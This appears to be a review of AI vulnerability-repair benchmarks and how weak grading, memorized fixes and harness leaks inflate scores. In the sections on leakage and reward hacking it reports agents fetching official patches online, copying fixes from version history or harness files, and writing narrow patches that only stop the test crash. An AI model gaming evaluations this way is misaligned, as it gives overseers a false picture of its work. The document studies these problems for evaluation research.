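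The exploit is also the only check here, and Shen and colleagues warn that blocking a single proof-of-concept exploit doesn't guarantee a sound fix. When Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 in SWE-agent, it went from 3 fixes to 6, the best result in the study. They found that it often added input filters, which stopped the exploits but did not always remove the root cause.

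## PatchBench: old vulnerabilities moved into unfamiliar code

Some of PatchEval's original tests were too strict, while SEC-bench's are too lenient, because any patch passes if it compiles and stops the original PoC. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passes 97.3% of SEC-bench's 300 tasks. Shen and colleagues suspected that memorized fixes and patches that merely suppress the crash had inflated this score. They measured how often agents' patches resembled the official ones, then built PatchBench by moving old flaws into altered code and adding much stronger checks. On PatchBench, the same agent still blocks 97.2% of the PoCs but correctly fixes only 59.2% of the flaws.

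### SEC-bench and the crash stack

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents to build its tasks, starting from 898 public CVEs in C and C++ projects. One agent got each vulnerable version to compile, another found or wrote a PoC, and a third cut the official fix down to the relevant lines. Two of the researchers then inspected the results. The process produced 200 tasks. The 300-task version that Shen and colleagues used also includes flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service for open-source projects.

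The automated process worked for 21 of 34 candidates from mruby but only 2 of 48 from PHP. Lee and colleagues attribute PHP's low rate to its large codebase and many interdependent parts. Production systems often have both, so the process probably dropped many of the flaws most like those found in production. The official fixes for the 200 tasks average only 17 lines.

In 2025 the best agent, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 34.0% of the 200 tasks. Agents have since become very good at stopping a known crash, but they often do it by changing code close to the crash. Shen and colleagues found that 81% of Codex's patches changed a function on the crash stack. That is often the right place, since the developers fixed most of these flaws there too. But in the 92 of 300 tasks where the developers' fix was off the crash stack, 64% of Codex's patches still changed a function on it.

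### Measuring similarity to the official fix

One SEC-bench task comes from OpenEXR, an image library. Codex added the same boundary check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. It also wrote a different error message, added a comment and changed a loop. A plain text comparison would make the two patches look less alike than they are, so Shen and colleagues devised a measure called DiffBLEU:

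**DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU + 0.3 × BLEU_w + 0.2 × Match_ast + 0.2 × Match_df**

Each term runs from 0 to 1:

- BLEU, a measure from machine translation, is based on the share of short word sequences in the agent's patch that also occur in the developers' patch.
- BLEU_w is the same measure with extra weight on the programming language's keywords, such as "if" and "return".
- Match_ast compares the structure of the code around the two patches, using the syntax trees that a compiler would build from it.
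- Match_df compares how values flow between variables in that code.

Before computing the two BLEU terms, the software deletes comments and replaces literal values, such as the text of error messages, with placeholders. It also keeps added and removed lines apart, so adding a line never counts as a match for deleting it.

Shen and colleagues call a patch memorized if it scores above 0.75. Identical wording contributes only 0.6, so the surrounding code must also partly match. A perfect match in the surrounding code contributes 0.4, so the two BLEU terms must still average about 0.58.

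To choose the threshold, three security researchers judged whether 100 patches by another model, Kimi K2.6, were substantially similar to the developers' fixes. They then judged another 100 patches to test the threshold. DiffBLEU flagged no patch that the researchers considered different, and 1.1% of the patches it didn't flag were similar. In a sample of 100, that must be one patch out of roughly 90, so the finding of no false alarms is based on only about ten flagged patches. Because the researchers were judging similarity, their labels can't show whether a model had remembered anything.

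Shen and colleagues then applied DiffBLEU to patches for SEC-bench. They ran each model in two ways, first on its own with only the faulty code and related definitions, and then as an agent with the whole repository, the PoC and the build tools.

| Model | Above 0.75, model alone | Above 0.75, as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
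| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

Close similarity to the official fix is evidence of memorization, because most flaws can be fixed in several ways and the official fixes had been public for years. It isn't proof, because some flaws have one obvious fix. For example, when a program reads past the end of an array, most programmers would add a check just before the read, and there are few ways to write one.

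The higher share for agents also has more than one possible explanation. Shen and colleagues suggest that seeing more of the project helps a model recall the fix. But agents can also test their patches, so they probably produce more good ones, and good patches for the same flaw tend to look alike. Agents could also have found the official fixes online. Shen and colleagues describe disabling web search for PatchBench but mention no such step for SEC-bench, and Pogorelec reports in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) that an agent in another experiment fetched the official fix from the web.

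The 25% figure could also understate contamination. A model might have memorized which file contained the vulnerability and then written its own fix, which DiffBLEU would not flag.

Comparing a model's patches for flaws published before and after its training data ends would help show whether it remembers a fix or reaches the same one independently. Lee and colleagues compared success rates in this way on a small scale in 2025. GPT-4o patched 5 of 15 older flaws and 6 of 15 newer ones, while Claude 3 Haiku patched 3 of the older flaws and 2 of the newer ones. These samples are too small to rule out a substantial effect of memory, and both models are now old.

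### Moving the flaws

The flaws in PatchBench come from ARVO, a collection of bugs that OSS-Fuzz found. For each bug, ARVO includes a PoC, the developers' patch, and the tools to rebuild the program. Shen and colleagues first identified the functions that each patch affected. If the patch changed a shared definition, such as a data structure, they looked for the functions that used it while the PoC ran.

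They then ran the PoC and recorded two call chains, one when the program first reached the patched code and one at the crash. They kept a flaw only if none of the patched functions were on the crash stack and the overlap between the two chains was at most one half. Overlap is the number of functions in both chains divided by the number in at least one. Suppose the program reaches the faulty code through main, load and compile, and the call chain at the crash is main, load, run and read. Two of the five functions are in both chains, so the overlap is 0.4 and the flaw qualifies.

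Next, they moved each flaw into a newer version of its project. Reversing the developers' patch gives a change that reintroduces the flaw. A program used binary search to look through the project's history for the newest version where this change could be applied. The altered version had to compile and crash with the same sanitizer error, and the developers' patch had to stop the crash.

A model could still have reproduced the old fix word for word, so Shen and colleagues rewrote the code around the flaw without changing its behavior. They used automatic tools to rename variables, restructure loops, reorder code and insert distracting statements. Another tool made larger changes, such as moving a condition into its own function. They manually repaired any rewrite that broke the program.

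These steps make exact copying useless, but they don't make the project unfamiliar. A model may have trained on the current, fixed version of the same file, or on a bug report that explains what caused the flaw.

Shen and colleagues also checked every official fix by hand. For a memory error in the graphics library Skia, the fix recorded in ARVO only deleted a setting. This changed how the test program interpreted its input, so the PoC no longer triggered the error, but the flaw remained. An automatic check that the PoC triggers the error before the fix but not after it would accept this patch. They discarded such cases. More often the fix was sound but included unrelated edits, which they removed to produce the reference patch.

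Finally, they kept only projects that a fuzzer could run and whose unit tests would compile. This left 213 tasks from 32 projects.

### Checking security and behavior

The mruby flaw from the first section, CVE-2022-1276, shows why PatchBench needs several kinds of checks. The compiler should have packed the arguments into an array when there were 15. In certain assignments, such as replacing part of a string, the new value and any keyword arguments count as two of the 15, so packing should start at 13 ordinary arguments. One line set the threshold at 14 instead. With exactly 13, the compiler left the arguments unpacked, and the virtual machine treated the first one as the packed array.

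The agent made the virtual machine check that the first argument really was an array. What happens next depends on the input:

- If the first argument is a number, as in the PoC, the check stops the crash.
- If the first argument happens to be an array, it passes the check. The virtual machine then unpacks it as if it were the whole argument list, and the program silently computes a wrong result.
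- If the program assigns to part of an array instead of a string, the virtual machine reads the arguments through a different routine. The agent added no check there, so the program still reads out of bounds.

The original PoC tests only the first of these inputs. To find others, Shen and colleagues ran two fuzzers on the vulnerable program for ten minutes each. One followed the PoC's path through the program and then branched off at different points. It found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw. The other, an ordinary fuzzer that explores the program more widely, found a median of 4.

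They ran all the inputs on the vulnerable program and on the version with the reference patch. Inputs that crashed only the vulnerable program became additional PoCs. Inputs that crashed neither became harmless test cases.

A patch passes the security check if none of the PoCs triggers a sanitizer error. It passes the semantic check if it meets three conditions:

- Harmless inputs trigger no sanitizer errors.
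- The program's output on those inputs matches that of the reference version.
- Every unit test that passes on the reference version still passes.

"Output" can mean decoded values, returned results or file contents, depending on the program. Shen and colleagues ran the reference version three times and excluded any input whose output varied between runs. Each task needed only one harmless input with a comparable output, so this check may be much stronger for some tasks than for others.

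Meta (2025) had tried a similar approach in AutoPatchBench, which contains 136 ARVO flaws. The benchmark fuzzed each patch for ten minutes, then compared the patched program's variables and return values at runtime with those of the developers' fixed version. Meta tested several models on the 113 simpler flaws, each with its root cause in a single function. The models produced a patch that compiled and blocked the PoC in about 60% of tasks, but passed the additional checks in only 5% to 11%.

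Those checks still let many bad patches through. Security experts reviewed 44 patches that had survived fuzzing and accepted only 5. Meta's comparison of internal values had passed those 5 and another 7 that the experts rejected. Shen and colleagues are concerned that such a comparison could also reject good patches, because two correct programs can produce the same output with different internal values. That didn't happen to any of the 5 good patches, but 5 is too few to rule it out. PatchBench avoids the problem by comparing only the output.

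Meta's low scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform. Its patching program used models from early 2025 and could change only functions on the crash stack, so it could not fix a root cause elsewhere.

### Results for 11 agents

All agents had a budget of $5 per task, except Atlantis, which had $20. A task counts as solved if the patch passes both the security and the semantic check.

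| Agent | Blocked the PoC | Passed security | Passed semantics | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
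| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

On average, the agents blocked the PoC in 83.1% of tasks but solved 45.3%, so the PoC pass rate overstated their success by a factor of 1.83. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any agent.

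The PoC pass rate is also a poor way to rank the agents. OpenHands with GPT-5 blocked 96.2% of the PoCs and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash blocked 77.9%, yet the Gemini agent solved more tasks, by less than two percentage points.

Codex wrote 81 patches that blocked the PoC but failed other checks. In 41 of them, it added a narrow guard near the crash. For example, in the chemistry library RDKit, it enlarged an array just before the point of overflow. Other inputs could still carry the same bad values into different arrays.

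In other cases an agent stopped every known crash but changed what the program did. Assimp, a library that reads 3D models, had a loop that skipped some faces of a model without updating its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces in the result. Some agents deleted the code that crashed, along with the feature it supported. In nDPI, a tool for analyzing network traffic, Buttercup removed an entire block that extracted information about encrypted connections. Less often, an agent added a check so broad that it rejected valid input.

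The output comparison caught many errors that the other checks missed. Without it, the average share of tasks solved would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. Because the comparison could also reject correct patches, Shen and colleagues reviewed the 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that all 18 were wrong.

Some bad patches still passed every check. Codex solved 126 tasks by the benchmark's count, but manual review found the patches for roughly 7% of these incomplete. Excluding them leaves 117 solved tasks, or 55% of all tasks.

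Raising the spending limit hardly helped. When Shen and colleagues allowed up to $25 per task, Codex solved 61.5% of tasks, up from 59.2%, with no further gain beyond $15. Claude Code gained 1.4 points, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 2.3. Almost no runs reached the limit at $25.

This may be because the agents had little reason to continue. They were told to fix the root cause, but the commands provided for checking a patch only compiled the program and ran the original PoC. A patch that added a narrow check would compile and stop the PoC from crashing the program. The budget test therefore doesn't show what an agent could do if it had to look for other crashing inputs or run the unit tests before finishing. All the models also ran at medium reasoning effort, and a higher setting might have helped.

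### Specialized systems and general agents

Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck were the top three systems in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a US government competition for software that finds and repairs flaws. On PatchBench, Buttercup and RoboDuck used GPT-5.6 Sol, and Atlantis used both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Each solved fewer tasks than Codex did with GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

Shen and colleagues attribute this largely to designs that compensated for weaker models. For example, one component of Atlantis limits every patch to a single function, which rules out some correct fixes. Buttercup produced no patch in 23.5% of tasks because its search tool failed to find the relevant code. Atlantis's developers, Team Atlanta, tested ten combinations of models and general coding agents in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) and found that changing the model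 usually made more difference than changing the agent.

RoboDuck solved the fewest tasks but had the highest share of correct patches among those that blocked the PoC, with 63 of 99 (64%). Codex had 126 of 207 (61%), and the difference is small enough to be chance. RoboDuck lets the model stop when it isn't confident of a fix, which may explain why it submitted fewer patches. For a company whose engineers must review every patch, the share of correct patches may matter as much as the total number of tasks solved.

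### Weak grading or memory?

Codex's PoC pass rate was 97.3% on SEC-bench and 97.2% on PatchBench, even though the share of its patches above the DiffBLEU threshold fell from 22.0% to zero. If memorized fixes had accounted for much of its SEC-bench score, the pass rate should have fallen too. The stronger checks lowered the score by 38 points. These results suggest that weak grading inflates PoC scores more than memorization does.

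The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ. Every PatchBench flaw has its root cause off the crash stack, the situation in which a patch near the crash is most likely to be wrong. Only 92 of the 300 SEC-bench tasks share this trait. If the 38-point gap applied to those 92 tasks and the PoC pass rate were accurate for the rest, better checks would lower Codex's SEC-bench score by about 12 points. The real drop would probably be larger, since patches for the other tasks can also pass the PoC check and be wrong, but it might well be less than 38 points.

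The choice of flaws also affects the similarity scores. About 40% of the agents' patches on PatchBench had a DiffBLEU score of zero because they changed none of the code that the reference patch changed. An agent that patches the crash site will get a low score whether or not it has memorized the official fix.

Memory could also matter more for correct repairs than for PoC scores. An agent can nearly always block a PoC with a simple check, so forgetting the official fix barely lowers its PoC score. Finding the root cause is harder, and remembering the fix could help more there. In terms of the earlier equation, PatchBench provides good evidence that S − B, the effect of weak grading, can be large. It provides little evidence about B − U, the effect of contamination.

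Measuring both would require running the same agent on the original and moved versions of each flaw, with the full set of checks on each version. Any difference in the number of correct patches would then reflect memory and any difficulty the rewritten code added.

### Other kinds of flaws and newer models

PatchBench covers only C and C++ flaws that a sanitizer can detect, in projects that a fuzzer can run. A missing permission check would not qualify, because the program doesn't crash when the wrong person reads a file. The agents also start with a working PoC and a sanitizer report. These conditions make the tasks easier than much production work, but PatchBench chose flaws whose root causes are far from the crash, which makes them harder to fix than the average memory error. The 59% figure could therefore be higher or lower than the share of production flaws Codex would fix.

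A broader benchmark suggests that success varies with the kind of flaw. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) planted new flaws in real projects in eight languages and did not tell the agents what or where they were. A patch had to block the researchers' exploits and pass tests of the program's normal functions. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score, succeeding in 67.1% of attempts, and it did better on C and C++ (75.0%) than on any other language group. The best score on Python was 58.6%. For flaws in logins and user sessions, the best agent succeeded in 59.8% of attempts, compared with 79.5% for cryptography and the handling of secrets.

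Opus 5.5 scored higher on C and C++ than any agent did on PatchBench, even though it had to find the flaws itself. It may be a better model, but the flaws may also have been easier to repair, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did not select for root causes far from a crash.

Newer models have also replaced the ones Shen and colleagues tested. SEC-bench's successor, *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), measures how well agents produce PoCs, so it doesn't update the repair scores. The closest recent comparison is Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which also uses OSS-Fuzz crashes and compares each patched program with the maintainers' version on hidden inputs. In its November results, GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.3%. The gap equals about two of the benchmark's 116 tasks, 60 of which involve finding a PoC instead of writing a patch. The overall scores therefore don't show a large improvement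 in repair between these two models, but there could still be one.

Vals AI also counts a model's refusal to work on a security task as a failure. This may be why GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.1%, although it came within three points of the top score on CWE-bench.

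## The Northwestern study: 112 bugs graded by the maintainers' own tests

PatchBench needs programs that a fuzzer can run and a hand-checked reference patch for every flaw. Developers often add a test when they fix a bug, so many projects already have a check that takes less work to set up. In October 2026, Le and colleagues at Northwestern University used these tests to grade patches for 112 old bugs in 84 open-source projects. Patches from the best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the PoC for 90.2% of the bugs but passed the developers' tests for only 60.7%. They also studied how much a score depends on the harness, which sometimes exposed the answer to the agent and sometimes rejected a correct patch.

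### Four checks

Of the 112 bugs, 62 are in Go projects, 25 in C and C++, and 25 in Rust. The harness builds the patched program, runs the PoC, runs the existing regression tests, then adds the developer's test and runs the tests again. Le and colleagues kept a bug only if the official fix passed all four checks. By default, agents had 30 minutes and 500 turns per bug, no internet access, and a copy of the project without its version history.

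The PHP bug from the first section illustrates the last check. PHP's range() function gives each argument a type number: 5 for a decimal number, 6 for text and 7 for an array. If either type is 6 or more, the function adds the two together. A total below 12 is supposed to mean that one argument is a number, so range() counts in numbers. Otherwise, it treats both arguments as text. The types in range(9.9, []) are 5 and 7, which add up to 12, so PHP treated 9.9 as text and crashed.

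The developers replaced the sum with a separate check of each argument, while the cruder patch kept the sum and rejected non-text arguments just before the crash. Both patches pass the first three checks. The developers' test calls range(9.9, '0') and expects ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9, so the cruder patch fails it.

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this test, whose title includes range(9.9, '0') as a call that crashed before the fix. (This implies that range() also assigns type 7 to a quoted digit.) The same line of code can therefore serve as a PoC, which shows only whether PHP crashes, or as a developer's test, which also checks the result.

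### Build instructions and the form of the PoC

In their first two experiments, Le and colleagues varied what they gave the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.0 in the OpenCode harness. They ran it without build instructions, then with the scripts for building and testing each project. For the Go, C and C++ bugs, they also ran it with the scripts and the PoC.

| Bugs | Information given | Stopped the PoC | Passed the developer's test |
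|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ (25) | No build instructions | 72.0% | 28.0% |
| C/C++ (25) | Build instructions | 92.0% | 36.0% |
| C/C++ (25) | Build instructions and PoC | 92.0% | 36.0% |
| Go (62) | No build instructions | 72.6% | 40.3% |
| Go (62) | Build instructions | 69.4% | 41.9% |
| Go (62) | Build instructions and PoC | 95.2% | 48.4% |
| Rust (25) | No build instructions | 80.0% | 56.0% |
| Rust (25) | Build instructions | 84.0% | 56.0% |

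Build instructions raised the PoC pass rate by 20 points in C and C++ but made little difference in Go and Rust. An agent has to build the program to test its patch, and C and C++ projects use many different build systems, while most Go and Rust projects build with the same standard commands.

Le and colleagues conclude that the instructions mainly raised the PoC pass rate and did little for patch quality. The C and C++ figures don't clearly support this. With the instructions, the agent stopped 23 PoCs instead of 18 and passed 9 developer tests instead of 7, so both results rose by about 28%. There are too few bugs to tell whether the instructions help more with one than the other.

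Each figure also comes from a single run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Chance has a larger effect on scores from a smaller set of bugs. The drop in Go, from 45 PoCs stopped to 43, is probably noise.

Showing the agent the PoC helped it stop 16 more PoCs in Go but pass only 4 more developers' tests, so seeing the PoC evidently helped much more with blocking it than with fully repairing the bug. In C and C++, showing the PoC changed neither rate. Le and colleagues attribute this difference between languages to the form of the PoC. A Go PoC is a short program that calls the faulty function, so the agent can see how the function is used, while a C or C++ PoC is a file of binary data that reveals very little.

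Other explanations are possible. The agent had already stopped 23 of the 25 C and C++ PoCs without seeing them, which left almost no room for improvement. The bug descriptions also included a sanitizer's crash report. In addition, the researchers' inventory lists only 10 of the 25 PoCs as binary, with 10 text files and 5 source programs. A better test would give an agent the same Go bug with a readable PoC and then with an opaque one.

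### Three generations of models

The third experiment used the same harness with three models. The prompt included build instructions but no PoC.

| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed regression tests | Passed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Of the 101 Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the PoC, 33 failed the developer's test. Memorized fixes can't explain most of this gap, because an exact copy of the official fix would pass both checks.

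Le and colleagues say that success on the developers' tests improves much more slowly than success on PoCs, but their figures support this only from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5. From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the pass rate rose by 16.9 points on the developers' tests and by 12.5 points on PoCs. The PoC rate was already high and had less room to rise, but the gap still narrowed from 33.9 points to 29.5.

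The existing regression tests rejected very few patches. A company fixing a new bug doesn't yet have a developer's test for that bug, so it would have accepted many of the patches that failed in this study.

Yu and colleagues, from the same research group, had found a similar gap in March with different repair systems. They ran three systems, each with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 209 flaws in C and C++ projects. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the PoC and passed the existing tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developer's tests. They judged that 680 of these broke the program's specified behavior, as in the PHP example, and that 515 changed the wrong function.

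### Can a developer's test be too strict?

A correct repair can still fail a developer's test. For example, when Python's developers fixed a crash in the function sys.remote_exec, their test required invalid input to raise a TypeError. A patch that safely rejected the same input with a different error would fail.

Such problems are common in general coding benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Overly strict tests are one of the main causes, along with vague prompts, misleading prompts and tests that check too little. PatchEval's team had to revise some of its tests for the same reason.

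Le and colleagues accept that some of the developers' tests may be incomplete or too narrow. But they say they excluded fixes without meaningful tests and took the tests directly from the projects, so patches are judged by the maintainers' standard rather than their own. They treat a pass as evidence that a patch matches the maintainers' intentions, not as proof that it is correct.

This reply addresses possible researcher bias but doesn't make a narrow test any broader. Requiring the official fix to pass doesn't help either, as PatchEval's similar rule showed. But some details that look arbitrary do matter. If existing programs are written to handle a TypeError, a different error could break them, and the maintainers would have good reason to reject the patch.

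Some patches pass the developers' tests without being good, so the pass rate is not a lower bound on the quality of the patches, although Le and colleagues also recommend treating it as one. Yu and colleagues compared 1,702 passing patches with the official fixes and found that 74% were equivalent. Another 10% evaded a safety check, for instance by deleting it or by making a buffer far larger than necessary. Most of the rest worked but were slower or less clear.

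The 60.7% for Opus 4.7 could therefore be too high or too low. If a tenth of its 68 passing patches were bad, the true figure would be about 55%. If all 68 were good, and a third of the other 33 patches, which only stopped the PoC, were also good, it would be about 71%. Reviewing those 101 patches by hand would show how many are good.

### How answers leaked

Le and colleagues also ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and recorded three ways in which it found the official fix.

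The first was web search, which Claude Code allows by default. The bug was in xz, a Go package for compressed data, where a function could be made to read input without limit. After reading the bug description, the agent made four web requests, the last of which fetched the official patch. Its own patch passed the PoC check and the developer's test. Turning off the search tool isn't enough to prevent this, because an agent with a command line can download the official patch in other ways.

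The agent also used version history. Bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from web pages, had a bug in how it compared HTML tag names. The bug description mentioned an earlier, related issue. The agent searched the project's history for it, found the old fix and copied its approach almost line by line.

In the third case, the harness exposed too many of its own files to the agent. The agent was supposed to read the build instructions in a folder that also contained the answers. It opened a configuration file there that listed the location of the official patch for a PHP bug, and then made exactly the same changes as that patch.

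The bluemonday case is less clearly a leak than the other two. Le and colleagues point out that a human developer would have searched the history the same way, and the old fix was already there when the new bug appeared. Their default harness deletes the whole history, which also removes information a company's engineers would have. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) removes only the commits made after the buggy version. On 300 general coding tasks, this lowered Opus 4.7's score by 8.0 points and Kimi 2.6's by 5.0.

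The effect can be larger when web access is also available. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an automated auditor to review Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-Bench Pro, and it classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix. When Jain removed the version history and blocked most internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score fell by much less than 63%, so the model could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Some of the drop may have come from losing access to online documentation rather than from leakage.

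Leakage also varies with the model and the setup. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing later commits from SWE-Bench Pro lowered Opus 4.6's score by 6.9 points. Jain removed web access as well and found a drop of less than one point for the same model. These are general coding benchmarks, so the size of the drops may not carry over to security bugs, where public advisories often link directly to the fix.

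### Correct work marked as failed

Other faults in the harness lowered scores. Before Claude Code runs a command, it uses a smaller model to check whether the command is safe. The researchers' harness sent all requests through its own server, which had no connection to that smaller model. Each safety check stalled for about 120 seconds before it timed out and Claude Code ran the command anyway. The agent's log didn't show the cause, and Le and colleagues found it only by examining the server's record of requests to each model.

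The delay was the same for every command, but it affected large projects more because the agent needs more commands to search their folders and run their tests. At 120 seconds each, 15 commands would use up the study's standard limit of 30 minutes. If a small project needed 5 commands and a large one needed 14, the agent would lose 10 minutes on the small project and 28 on the large one, which would leave 2 minutes for the rest of the work on the large one. The results would then seem to show that the model can't handle large codebases.

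In the other case, the agent wrote a correct patch for Fiber, a Go web framework, and improved an existing test to cover the bug. The developers had changed the same test in their fix. When the harness tried to add their version, the two sets of changes conflicted, and the harness recorded a failure without running the test. In one full run, such conflicts affected about 32% of the bugs. The harness now restores the original test files before it adds the developers' test.

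*Decided or Open?* (2026) describes a simple way to detect patches wrongly marked as failing. Models often reproduce an official fix exactly, so if the harness fails such a copy, the harness or the tests are probably wrong.

Hardware limits can also change a score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, researchers ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with different amounts of memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Some of the extra successes came from approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites. Large production systems often need such test suites.

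### The survey and the guidelines

Le and colleagues then examined 13 benchmarks and datasets for nine possible problems, including weak checks, exposed version history, uncontrolled internet access and undocumented time limits. All five that they classed as agent benchmarks had at least one of these problems, and none of the 13 blocked internet access at the network level. They looked at how each benchmark was set up but did not rerun it, so the survey shows where scores could be wrong but not by how much.

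SEC-bench, for example, keeps each project's full history and allows internet access. Unless Shen and colleagues changed those settings, their agents could have found official fixes in the history or online.

Le and colleagues recommend that people who build or run benchmarks should:

- publish the exact prompt, the tools and the default settings;
- report scores with and without extra help, such as build scripts or the PoC;
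- report results on developer's tests alongside the PoC pass rate;
- keep official fixes and later version history out of the agent's reach;
- monitor all requests to models for hidden delays or failures;
- count a test that could not be added as a harness error, not a failed patch;
- publish the reason for each failure, such as a broken build, a timeout or a failed test.

A company can use the same points to judge a vendor's score. Pogorelec suggests asking whether the agent had internet access, what build instructions the prompt included, and how the vendor counted timeouts.

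### The half-hour limit

Le and colleagues included only projects that build and test in under half an hour, so the study provides little evidence about industrial systems that take longer. Half an hour is also the agent's default time limit. In a project that takes nearly that long, the agent could build and test its patch only once, with almost no time left to read code or correct a mistake.

Build time is not the same as size. Wireshark, a network analysis tool with about 6 million lines of code, contributed one bug. But LLVM (a set of tools for building compilers, about 9 million lines) and V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine, about 6 million lines) are absent. Together they supplied 50 of the 209 flaws in the earlier study by Yu and colleagues.

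Le and colleagues also expect their selection to favor well-maintained projects and bugs that are easy to reproduce, and they do not claim that their pass rates apply to bugs in general. Production scores could well be lower. In C and C++, the share of the 25 bugs whose PoCs the agent stopped was 20 percentage points lower without build instructions, even though every project built fairly quickly, and a private build system could cause more trouble.

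A company can remove some of these difficulties more easily than others. It can write build instructions once and reuse them for every bug, and it can give an agent more than 30 minutes. Slow tests would still make each attempt take a long time. Researchers could measure the effect of this delay by taking bugs from fast projects and adding several hours to each build, which would leave the code and the checks unchanged.

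## AIxCC: new bugs planted in real projects

Most of the benchmarks above use old, public flaws, so models may have seen the fixes in training. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) avoided this by having experts write new flaws into real open-source projects. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and its counterpart for health research, ARPA-H, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems had to find and patch flaws without human help, and together the systems patched 43 of the 63 planted flaws. Researchers later gave the same 63 flaws to general coding agents and reviewed the patches by hand. A 2025 agent produced patches for 53 flaws that passed every automatic check, but only 33 were correct.

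### Keeping the flaws new

The organizers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modeling them on past ones, and added a few real flaws that nobody had made public. In *SoK*, their review of the competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) say the aim was to avoid contamination. They include organizers and members of three finalist teams, so they had full access to the data but are not independent.

The rules in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) also made leakage unlikely. Teams did not know the projects in advance, and they could not compare the altered code with the public version to find the organizers' changes. During the final, their systems could reach little on the internet beyond approved language models and the files needed to build each project. Still, the models had probably been trained on earlier versions of programs such as curl and Wireshark.

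In a "full scan", a system had 12 hours to search a whole project. In a "delta scan", it had 6 hours to examine one recent code change. The full scans contained 33 of the planted flaws, and the delta scans contained 30. The final lasted about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

To score, a patch had to build, pass the functional tests, and stop every PoC for that flaw, whether it came from a team or the organizers. These checks are stronger than a single PoC. A system might have no way to run the functional tests itself. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes Team Atlanta's patching system, reports that the organizers also reviewed submitted patches by hand after the contest.

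Wrong submissions cost a team little. DARPA multiplied the points for each task by

**1 − (1 − r)⁴**

where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team with half of its submissions wrong lost only about 6% of its points. FuzzingBrain, which finished fourth, submitted 60 patches that counted toward its accuracy, and 14 of them were good. Its errors in all categories cost it about 8% of its score. A company whose engineers had to read 60 patches to find 14 good ones would probably consider that a much bigger problem.

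### Results of the final

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports the official results. Zhang and colleagues later counted more real flaws (ones the organizers had not planted).

| Flaws | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted (63 in total) | 54 | 43 |
| Real, official count | 18 | 11 |
| Real, later count | 25 | 12 |

The teams patched 68% of all planted flaws, or 80% of those they found. (Early news reports give 61%, because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws.) These figures combine the results of seven systems, so they overstate what a company could expect from any one of them. Atlantis, the winning system from Team Atlanta, had 31 accepted patches.

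In the official count, all 11 patches for real flaws were for Java projects. The teams found six real flaws in C projects and, as CyberScoop reported, patched none of them.

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task and compares it with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of any successful submission, which could be a PoC, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking these. A fix cost much more. Team Atlanta spent about $103,300 in the final, or roughly $3,300 per accepted patch, including the cost of finding the flaws.

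### Wireshark and the limits of the systems

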